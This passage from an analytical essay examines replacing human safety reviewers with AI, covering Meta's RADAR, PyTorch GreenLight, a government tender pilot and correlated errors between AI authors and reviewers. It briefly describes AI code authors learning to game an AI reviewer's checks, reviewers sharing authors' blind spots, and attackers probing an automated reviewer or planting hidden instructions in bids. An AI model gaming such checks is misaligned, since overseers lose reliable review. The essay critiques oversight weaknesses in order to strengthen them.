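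Meta may already have some of the missing evidence. When a person's change goes live before a colleague has reviewed it, the later review shows what RADAR missed. Meta does not report how many serious faults these reviews find, but that number would be more informative than either headline ratio.

### The case for expanding by risk

There is a good case for RADAR's design even if the AI is a worse reviewer than a person, because it gives human reviewers more time for the riskier changes. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for 1,000 changes, or six minutes each, and catch 10 of the 20 dangerous ones. If an AI approves 500 low-risk changes and misses the two dangerous ones among them, the reviewers have 12 minutes for each of the rest. If the extra time lets them catch more than 10 of the remaining 18 dangerous changes, fewer get through than before.

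This depends on reviewers spending the extra time on riskier changes. Meta argues that RADAR makes this possible, but doesn't measure whether reviewers catch more faults. With the number of changes at the company growing by half in a year, reviewers may need the saved time just to keep up. Even then, without RADAR, human review would probably be quicker and shallower.

Reviewers may also contribute little to easy changes. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people at the web company approved more than half of all pull requests (the usual term outside Meta for proposed changes) without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Stark, writing for the software company Ona, describes two weeks of tracking pull requests to which the human reviewer added only approval. These were consistently small and touched nothing sensitive, so Ona wrote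 a policy for approving such changes automatically. However, reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, and programmers may have been careful because they expected someone to read it.

Expanding automatic approval in stages also limits the harm from misjudging which changes are safe. A company can start with changes to comments and unused code, watch the results, and stop if they get worse. Engineers can quickly undo most software changes, whereas doctors can't undo a missed cancer. But reverting the code won't restore deleted customer records or make a leaked password secret again, so a risk score should reflect whether the damage is reversible as well as how likely it is.

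A company can still expand automatic approval too soon because of good early results. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, the software company Customer.io reports no production incidents among 500 AI-approved pull requests. By the rule of three, the true incident rate could be as high as 0.6%. Even with no reviewer, if one such change in 1,000 causes an incident, a set of 500 changes would have no incidents about 61% of the time.

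Sorting errors also limit the approach. Vercel's classifier, which is tuned to overstate risk, rates 93% of changes that affect data integrity and 92% of security changes as high-risk. That is a strong result, but 80 of every 1,000 security changes still get a lower rating. Those 80 may be mostly trivial or may be the ones whose danger is hardest to see, so Vercel would need to know how many of them are dangerous.

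### When the risk score depends on human review

A risk score that learns from past changes can underestimate the risk of changes that human reviewers made safer. For most of a company's history, people reviewed nearly everything, so its records show how much harm each kind of change caused after review. Suppose 5% of changes to a certain settings file contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch four out of five of those faults. Only 1% of the changes cause trouble, so a model trained on that history would give them a low score and send them to the AI. If the AI can't spot those faults, the rate of trouble rises from 1% to 5%.

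Meta could guard against this by training the score on what reviewers caught as well as on what went wrong later. It could also keep sending a random sample of low-risk changes to human reviewers. Without that sample, it would gradually lose the ability to notice when a category of changes had become dangerous. As one safeguard, Meta checks the record of established automated sources over the previous 60 days, but a good record may also be partly due to the people who reviewed the source's changes.

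### Harms that reverts and incidents don't record

Some bad changes cause neither a revert nor an incident. A security flaw can remain in the code for years until an attacker finds it, and by then the company may not trace it to the change that introduced it. Meta acknowledges that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that they make some reverts only as a precaution.

Other changes work as intended but leave the code harder to maintain. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that code written by agents adds more redundancy and technical debt per change than code written by people. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates for whoever has to modify the code later. If an agent copies a password check into five places instead of reusing one, the code still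 works, but someone who later fixes a flaw in the check may miss one of the copies.

A change can also be unnecessary. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the open-source database software Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that much AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom without fixing the cause. A reviewer who knows the project can ask why anyone wants the change. RADAR uses its language model mainly to assess whether a change is safe to land, and one that hides a fault's symptom may look very safe.

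The spread of knowledge through code review is even harder to measure. Meta examined this effect among its engineers and considers the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes that RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review. That is plausible while RADAR mostly handles the removal of unused code, since reviewers learn little from approving such changes. Meta expects that the balance may shift as automation takes on more, and the engineers who must review the riskiest changes would then lack knowledge of the code.

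### Authors who adapt to the reviewer

Developers soon learn what an automatic reviewer approves. This can encourage smaller, better-tested changes, which are easier to check. But an author in a hurry could split one risky change into several that each look harmless. The first might add unused code that can read customers' addresses, and the second might connect that code to a public page. A system that scores each change separately could approve both. European railway law addresses a similar problem by requiring companies to consider recent small changes together, and a code reviewer could do the same for changes to related files.

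Companies have blocked some of the easier ways for engineers to influence whether a change is approved automatically. Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes as low-risk. Vercel makes its classifier quote lines from the code before giving a rating, so that it bases the rating on the code rather than the author's title. Neither rule stops an author from learning by trial and error which code gets a low-risk rating.

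AI authors could adapt to the reviewer faster than human authors, because developers can train them on its verdicts. A model rewarded whenever its change passes may learn to write code that the reviewer approves, whether or not the code is safe. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz warns of models gaming the checks and of developers relying on the reviewer too much. Even without such training, an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code.

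Automatic approval can also attract more submissions. Lamb reports that open pull requests at DataFusion rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened 12 in under three hours. The effort of writing a change used to discourage careless submissions. RADAR's daily caps are a sensible defence against such a surge.

### PyTorch's GreenLight

PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library that began at Meta, has adopted a version of RADAR. In its May 2026 playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) planned to restrict automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the affected files. The system was "predicated on trust of the author". PyTorch intended to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering its standard for accepting code. By November, PyTorch was using the system under the name GreenLight,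 according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

The restriction is sensible protection against accidents, because maintainers know the code and answer for what they submit. It is weaker against an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account. Under ordinary review, the attacker also has to get the change past a second person, but with automatic approval the second check is an AI. Because GreenLight is open-source, the attacker may be able to test changes on a copy first.

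RADAR's rules exclude open-source code, so Meta's record provides little direct evidence about GreenLight. PyTorch offered only the assurance that RADAR's approvals inside Meta "are good". PyTorch could learn more if a second maintainer reviewed a random sample of GreenLight's approvals without knowing which ones the AI had passed.

Other projects may soon face the same choice. Since September 2026, administrators on GitHub have been able to let its AI reviewer, Copilot, approve pull requests (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default.

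### OpenAI's reviewer and the power to block

At OpenAI, an AI security reviewer now checks every engineer's pull request and can block it without human intervention, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026), a summary of a report in The New Stack. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers under a coordinating agent that can approve or block changes.

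An AI that can only block changes cannot reduce safety as long as people review as carefully as before, because it adds a check and removes none. Suppose human reviewers catch 60% of dangerous changes and the AI catches 50%, independently of which ones the humans catch. Together they miss 20%. If the reviewers start to rely on the AI and catch only 20%, the two together miss 40%, the same share the humans missed without it.

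In December 2025, when its AI reviewer already covered every internal pull request, OpenAI explained that it prioritized precision (the share of alarms that are right) over recall (the share of real problems caught). It said that engineers abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. That priority makes sense for a tool that assists a human reviewer, but one that replaces the human needs high recall, which NVIDIA prioritized for its requirement reviewer.

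The approval figures that companies publish share this limitation. Trębacz reports that 80% of reactions to the OpenAI reviewer's comments were positive, and Stark reports that engineers accepted 88% of the comments from Ona's reviewer. Both figures cover only the faults that the AI pointed out, so an AI that missed nine faults in ten would score even higher if its comments were always right.

According to Four Signals, Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, argues that people should move from reviewing finished code to discussing its purpose and design beforehand. Such discussions could prevent the unnecessary changes that Lamb complains about, perhaps with less effort than a review afterwards. They can't catch flaws that the AI introduces while writing the code. The automated reviewer would become the main safeguard against those flaws, and OpenAI would need to know what share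 of them it misses.

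## Government tenders: agreement with humans as evidence

Officials who score bids for government contracts seldom find out that a score was wrong, whereas engineers usually learn that a code reviewer was wrong when a bad change breaks a service. Two competent officials can score the same bid differently, and often nobody can prove which of them was right. A team that wants to replace one of them with an AI may therefore have no miss rates to compare.

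*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a pilot that relied instead on agreement with human reviewers. The paper comes from Data61, a research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Lionel Briand of the University of Ottawa. Normally, two officials independently score each bid on matters such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss the bid or a third person settles it. The reviewers' safety function is to ensure that no contract goes to a supplier whose bid breaks a mandatory requirement or contains false information.

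The pilot replaced one of the two officials with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Its prompt contained the bid, the relevant policies and the scoring rules, but no past decisions. The team left those out because a model that had learned from past scores would agree with officials partly by imitating them.

### The claim and the two arguments

The team made a *marginal-risk argument*, which holds that a new arrangement is no riskier than the old one without establishing how risky either is. It claimed that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable as the prior human-only process". To support this, the team prepared 200 synthetic tenders using historical scoring rules. A pair of humans and an AI-human pair each assessed all of them.

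The comparative argument is that replacing one human reviewer with the AI lowered inconsistency by 0.2 percentage points, from 3.0% for the human pair to 2.8% for the AI–human pair. The threshold argument is that 2.8% is below the 5% limit the team set in advance, with 95% confidence. The paper concludes that the government can safely adopt the AI review alongside the human process or as a partial replacement for it, and recommends continuing to monitor agreement and fairness.

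The paper's conclusion is much broader than its evidence. The team defined marginal risk over nine dimensions, including security, privacy and resilience, but reported figures only for inconsistency. The paper doesn't state how far apart two scores must be to count as inconsistent. The team also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but reported no numbers for either.

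### A limit above the whole baseline

The 5% limit is higher than the human pair's rate of inconsistency, so an AI–human pair that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would pass, even though it would be inconsistent 63% more often than the human pair.

The team also compared the wrong quantity with the threshold. The paper's general method for such cases requires the difference between the new and old arrangements to stay within a margin. That difference was −0.2 points, but the team compared the AI–human pair's rate, 2.8%, with the limit. A 5-point margin for the difference would have allowed the AI–human pair to be inconsistent up to 8% of the time.

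A proper non-inferiority test would use the difference between the two pairs' inconsistency rates and the uncertainty in that difference. If the two pairs' results are treated as independent samples of 200, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the difference is about 2.6 points. The data are compatible with an AI–human pair that is inconsistent almost twice as often as two humans. A test with a margin of 1 point would need about 3,600 tenders per pair, by the formula used earlier. A paired analysis could use fewer because both pairs assessed the same tenders, but it would require case-by-case results that the paper doesn't publish.

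The Data61 team's review of 112 earlier studies found that people often claim a system is "no worse" than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is or setting a numerical limit. The tender case sets a limit of 5%, but the paper doesn't explain why that is acceptable.

### Whether the result is really below 5%

Even the comparison with 5% depends on the statistical method. The 2.8% figure can't be a simple count of tenders, since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, so it is probably an average. The nearest whole count is six inconsistent tenders, or 3.0%.

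The usual normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of:

0.03 + 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200) = 4.98%

That is just inside the limit, but this approximation is unreliable for small counts because it treats the uncertainty as symmetrical. An exact method finds the true rate at which six or fewer inconsistent tenders would turn up only 5% of the time. That rate is 5.83%, which is over the limit. "95% confidence" can also mean a two-sided interval, whose upper end is higher still.

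| Method | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.98% | 5.36% |
| Exact | 5.83% | 6.41% |

Only one of the four figures supports the paper's conclusion. Even with only five inconsistent tenders, the exact one-sided bound would be about 5.2%, which is still too high.

The team may nevertheless have had a sound basis for its statement. It used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the figure each time. If reviewers scored each tender on ten criteria, for example, the average would be based on 2,000 judgements. If these were all independent, the upper bound would be only about 3.5%. Judgements about the same tender are unlikely to be independent, so the true bound would be somewhere in between. Publishing the interval would settle the matter.

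No statistical method can correct for cases that were missing from the test. Tenders generated from scoring rules tend to contain the problems those rules describe. They may leave out forged certificates, secret price coordination between bidders, or bids written to exploit the model's weaknesses. Such cases are rare, but they are a large part of the reason for having a second reviewer.

### Why agreement is not correctness

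Suppose two officials review 200 bids, four of them fraudulent. Each official rejects six honest bids for minor faults, including three that they both reject, and approves the rest. They disagree about six bids and agree about the other 194, or 97%. But both approved all four fraudulent bids, so each has a 100% miss rate for fraud.

Suppose an AI replaces the second official and makes the same decisions about the honest bids, but rejects all four fraudulent ones. The pair now disagrees about ten bids, or 5%, which is no longer below the pilot's limit. An AI that approved the fraudulent bids would have kept the rate at 3%, so a test based on agreement would favour the worse reviewer.

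When nearly every bid gets the same verdict, reviewers will also agree often by chance. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Krippendorff's alpha. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two officials in the example disagree on 3% of bids, and chance would produce 5.8% disagreement, so their alpha is about 0.48. Alpha still can't reveal an error that both reviewers make.

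Disagreement between two reviewers also exposes errors, because it makes them look at the bid again. If an AI predicted the official's score perfectly, inconsistency would fall to zero and the second review would no longer expose any errors. A drop in inconsistency from 3.0% to 2.8% could therefore mean that the reviewers made fewer mistakes or that they caught fewer of each other's.

Automation bias also weakens the monitoring that the paper recommends. The system is meant to give the remaining official its assessments and justifications, and an official who reads these before scoring will probably agree with the AI more often. Monitoring would be informative only if officials recorded their own scores first.

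### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who use language models to label text or grade answers face the same problem, and some of them have developed a better test of agreement. It comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test compares a model with individual members of a human group, to find out whether the model matches the rest of the group as well as a person does. It works as follows:

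1. At least three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The tester leaves out one person and, for each item, checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. A statistical test determines whether the model does better than the person after the person's score is reduced by a fixed allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model.
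4. The tester repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three officials accept or reject 100 bids, and the tester leaves out the first official. The model and that official match the other two equally well on 80 bids, the official does better on 12, and the model does better on 8. With ties counted for both, the official scores 92% and the model 88%. With only 100 bids, the model's true shortfall could be as large as about 11 points, so the model wins if the test allows a shortfall of 20 points but loses if it allows only 10.

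Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more to employ. For a safety reviewer, this order can be backwards, since organisations tend to use experts where mistakes are most harmful. The researchers say the choice may also take account of the consequences of mistakes. The allowance strongly affected the results of their experiments, where nearly every model failed with one below 0.05 and nearly every model passed with one above 0.3.

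At least one of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o, passed on nine of ten collections of human judgements with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a single task. When judging pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A tender office should test compliance, price and risk separately, because a model could pass overall and still be poor at one of them.

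### What a pass can justify

A pass is evidence that adding the model to the group is about as good as adding another person like those already in it, for similar items and within the chosen allowance. This is useful to someone who needs thousands of restaurant reviews labelled, but it gives much less support for replacing a safety reviewer.

One reason is that the test treats the group's judgement as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the answers are categories such as "accept" and "reject", a model gets a perfect score by always giving the majority's answer. It would also have to copy the majority's mistakes.

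The test can also be far too easy when danger is rare. If each official rejects only three of 100 bids, a program that accepts every bid can trail any official by at most 3 points, so it would pass even with the smallest suggested allowance. Calderon and colleagues found a real example in a set of summaries rated for factual consistency, where 89% of the scores were 5 out of 5. They acknowledge that a model that always answered "5" would pass.

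They propose giving more weight to items with rarer verdicts, so that the rejected bids together count as much as the accepted ones. The three rejected bids would then carry half the weight, and by their formula the 100 bids would provide only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Testers would therefore need many more rejected bids. Weighting also can't help with a fraudulent bid that the majority accepted, because the test counts it as good.

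A team could also make a model look good by comparing it with weak reviewers. Calderon and colleagues warn against this and want researchers to report how well the human reviewers agree with each other. They also recommend using at least three people, because with two the test only shows which of them the model resembles more. The tender pilot used two-person panels, so it could not have run the test properly.

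### What later studies found

The first version of the test works badly when many people each judge a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate ten pairs each, and its main result was uninformative because it had too little data on each person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solved this with a version that doesn't require a record of who made which judgement. It draws three human judgements of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement within the panel rises by more than a tenth. A limit set in a similar way for the tender pilot would be about 3.3%, well below the 5% that the team used.

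Across 201 model-dataset pairings, models passed 71 times with the standard prompt and 95 times with the best prompt for each. Several of the models were released in 2026, so an organisation can't assume that a current model will pass.

Omar and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that agreement can be a guide to correctness. One of their datasets is a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles with known right answers, of which the average person got 94% right. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people find these photographs easy and their mistakes are probably varied, whereas fraudulent bids are designed to fool everyone who reads them. Omar and colleagues state that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the humans.

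In a simulation with two groups who judged by different standards, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated the panel. This could penalise a good safety reviewer. If only one of five officials has worked in fraud investigation, a model that sides with that official against the other four will look like a poor substitute.

Results also depend on the task. He et al. replaced each member of a human panel in turn with a language model and tested whether the panel's agreement stayed nearly the same. It stayed nearly the same for film ratings, but they could not show that it did for fact-checking political statements. Checking a supplier's claims seems closer to fact-checking than to rating films.

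*From Directions to Regions* (2026) used the test on a labelling task and reports that a model won against all three people. This result should be interpreted with care because those people agreed only weakly with one another (0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance), and a model can match such people as well as they match each other without being reliable. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. If it is lower, they would prefer testers to collect better human judgements first.

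*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to the grading of student answers. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations tested passed. The study acknowledges that the 90 is an upper limit on what is possible. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some may pass by luck. If each of 56 unsuitable combinations had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 94% of the time. A tender office that tries many prompts should therefore check the one it chooses on bids it hasn't used before.

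### When there is no right answer to compare with

The Data61 team could reply to these objections that no one can measure accuracy if no correct score exists, and that no one ever measured it for the human officials either. Requiring proof of correctness from the AI alone would protect the existing process however poor it is. Consistency is also valuable in itself in public procurement, because a supplier's chances shouldn't depend on which official reads the bid.

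This is a fair defence of using agreement as evidence on value for money, where reasonable people weigh price against quality differently, but it is weaker for compliance. Whether a bid includes the required insurance certificate, whether its prices add up and whether its references are genuine all have right answers, even if they take time to find. Officials can plant such faults in test bids and measure how often the AI and the humans each miss them. They would then need agreement only for questions of judgement.

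For those questions, a few experienced officials could study a sample of bids for much longer than usual and agree on a score for each. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that compares how closely the model and ordinary reviewers match a trusted expert. These officials may be wrong too, but they are less likely to repeat the mistakes of someone who had an hour for each bid.

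Later outcomes can also provide evidence, as interval cancers did in the breast-screening trial. Audits, cancelled contracts and successful complaints from losing bidders reveal some bad decisions, but little about bids that reviewers wrongly rejected, because nobody finds out how those suppliers would have performed.

The tender team could also have looked for failures deliberately. Its general method for cases without a right answer includes adversarial exercises in which people or other AI systems try to expose weaknesses, but the paper reports no results from such exercises for the tender system. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. For the tender pilot, those experts might submit bids containing forged documents or hidden instructions to the model.

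The most useful addition may be to re-examine bids on which the AI and the official agreed. The existing process sends only disagreements for a second look, so it misses any mistake that both reviewers made. If investigators thoroughly checked 300 randomly chosen bids that both reviewers had approved and found no serious fault, the rule of three would put the share of such bids with a serious fault below about 1%. This would be tedious, because nearly all the bids would be fine, but the agreement rate, however high, cannot show how often both reviewers approve a bid with a serious fault.

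## When the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author

An author and a reviewer can make the same mistakes, just as two officials can both approve a forged bid. If one AI writes code and a similar AI reviews it, the reviewer may overlook the faults that the author tends to introduce.

A reviewer can therefore have a lower miss rate than the person it replaces and still let more harm through. Suppose a test set contains 900 slips, such as a wrong variable name, and 100 misunderstandings of how a system works. A human reviewer misses 20% of both kinds. An AI reviewer misses 5% of the slips and 60% of the misunderstandings, or 10.5% overall, about half the human's rate. But a capable AI author makes few slips. If 70 of every 100 faults in its code are misunderstandings, the AI reviewer misses about 44 of the 100 and the human misses 20.

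### How engineers calculate shared failures

If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous items and their failures are independent, both miss 1%. When engineers doubt that failures are independent, they often use the *beta-factor model*. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, explains that the model divides each component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those whose cause disables every component in the group. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction. If each check misses a fraction q of dangerous items, the fraction that both miss is:

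βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If 30% of each check's failures are shared, about 3.5% of dangerous items get past both checks (0.03 + 0.07²). The second check then misses about 35% of the dangerous items that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of dangerous items overall.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
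| 10% | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

Shared mistakes matter more as the checks get better. A beta factor of 30% multiplies the joint miss rate by 3.5 in the middle column and by 30 in the last.

To estimate β, engineers look for similarities between components, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location. For example, two pressure sensors on one pipe connection will both fail if solids plug the connection. The standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β, which gives values between 0.5% and 10% depending on the equipment. That range can't be applied to language models because their similarities are of a different kind, and may include much of their training text.

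### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all, and taking the majority answer. This would work extremely well if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against those of a reference program.

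Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding causes wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis rather than to the specification.

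Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose the voting method, objected that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process". He and several former students argued that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They added that none of the critics' experiments had tested independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested it on 20 other programs and also found that failures were not independent. The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports it.

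By the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, groups of three programs that voted on the output failed about one seventeenth as often as single programs. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. Their experiment showed that its benefit can't be calculated by multiplying failure rates together.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independent failures in systems with very low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak. Engineers therefore explicitly include shared failures in their calculations. For example, when inspectors find a deficiency in one component at a nuclear plant, NRC analysts raise both the probability that the component fails and the probability that the same deficiency disables its backups.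 The agency has found that the increased chance of shared failure often contributes substantially to the risk.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI authors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On a million further cases, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

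The main cause was a single geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent didn't remove the overlap. When two programs from different agents both sometimes failed, they failed on exactly the same cases in 55% of pairs, compared with 65% for programs from the same agent.

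Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Shared errors among language models

Writing the same wrong program is different from approving one, but a model that would have made a mistake itself is less likely to recognise it in someone else's work.

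Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on another 12,032 questions, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models may agree more often than chance partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the reason, a reviewing model that would choose the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models in this way, particularly those from the same company. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

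*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing an answer key. Similarity was measured as 0 if two models agreed only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agreed. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more, but after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

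Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective judges = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × average correlation between the judges' errors)

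On the main collection of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this collection and better than the panel on two others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

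These four studies measure how models' errors overlap when they answer or judge the same questions. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, come closer to the case of an author and a reviewer. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues then adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, and found that every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than the others', with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the smallest of these effects would raise that to 78% for its own, and the largest to 93%. The six were mostly small models, much weaker than the ones companies now use to review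 code, so the 71% probably doesn't carry over to those, though the preference for their own errors may.

### Same-product reviews on GitHub

AI review of AI-written code is already common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 public pull requests written by one AI product and reviewed by the same product or another. The same product reviewed 208,145 of them and a different one reviewed 45,269, with some receiving both kinds of review.

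Three of the four reviewers that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared wrote 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's code than on other code, whereas leniency might be expected to produce fewer. GitHub's Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on Copilot's pull requests and 1.49 on others. The fourth reviewer, OpenAI's Codex, showed almost no difference.

This is weak evidence that products review their own code more strictly. The gap came mostly from a minority of pull requests with many comments, and the two groups of pull requests may have differed in size, language and type of project. A reviewer can also leave many comments about style and miss a dangerous fault. Two products may run on the same underlying model, and one product may use several models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb state that they can't detect shared failures from their data, because the records don't include the models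 used or the true defects. They propose planting known defects in pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the author's model, a related model and an independent one.

### Remedies

One remedy is to use a reviewer from another model family. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its belonging to a different model family. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

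Song's counts also show how much overlap remained. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all planted errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed. Even these figures may make the mixed pair look better than it was, because the answer key was in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the automatic scoring may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also suggests that changing the model reduces the overlap without removing it. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

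Another approach is to change what the reviewer sees. In Song's experiment, withholding the original requirements, so that the reviewer couldn't just follow the author's reading of them, made little difference. Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem afresh, but it repeated the original error in 79% of cases. They had more success when they asked a fresh copy of the model only about the detail on which two rival answers differed, such as which side of an image shows an abnormality, without showing it either answer. This check overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. Giving the reviewer a fact that the author lacked, such as a record of how the program behaved in use, seems more likely to help, but neither experiment tried this.

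Tests that run the code don't depend on a model's opinion of it, but somebody has to choose the inputs and decide what the right outputs are. A model that does this may repeat the author's mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by language models mirrored the errors of the model that wrote the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests, even after correction, detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code. This result was obtained with inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of what the code should do.

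Human testers can have the same problem. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Tests reduce this overlap most reliably when the right answer comes from a separate source, such as Knight and Leveson's reference program or the equipment list at the nuclear plant in the earlier example.

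A company could also have a person check a random sample of the AI's approvals. Someone who checks 5% of them can catch at most about 5% of the dangerous items the AI approved. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that random audits were cheap but did little to reduce undetected errors. Combining several AI verifiers reduced them much more but was expensive. The sample is more useful for measuring the AI reviewer's errors than for catching them, because it can reveal a kind of error that the AI regularly approves.

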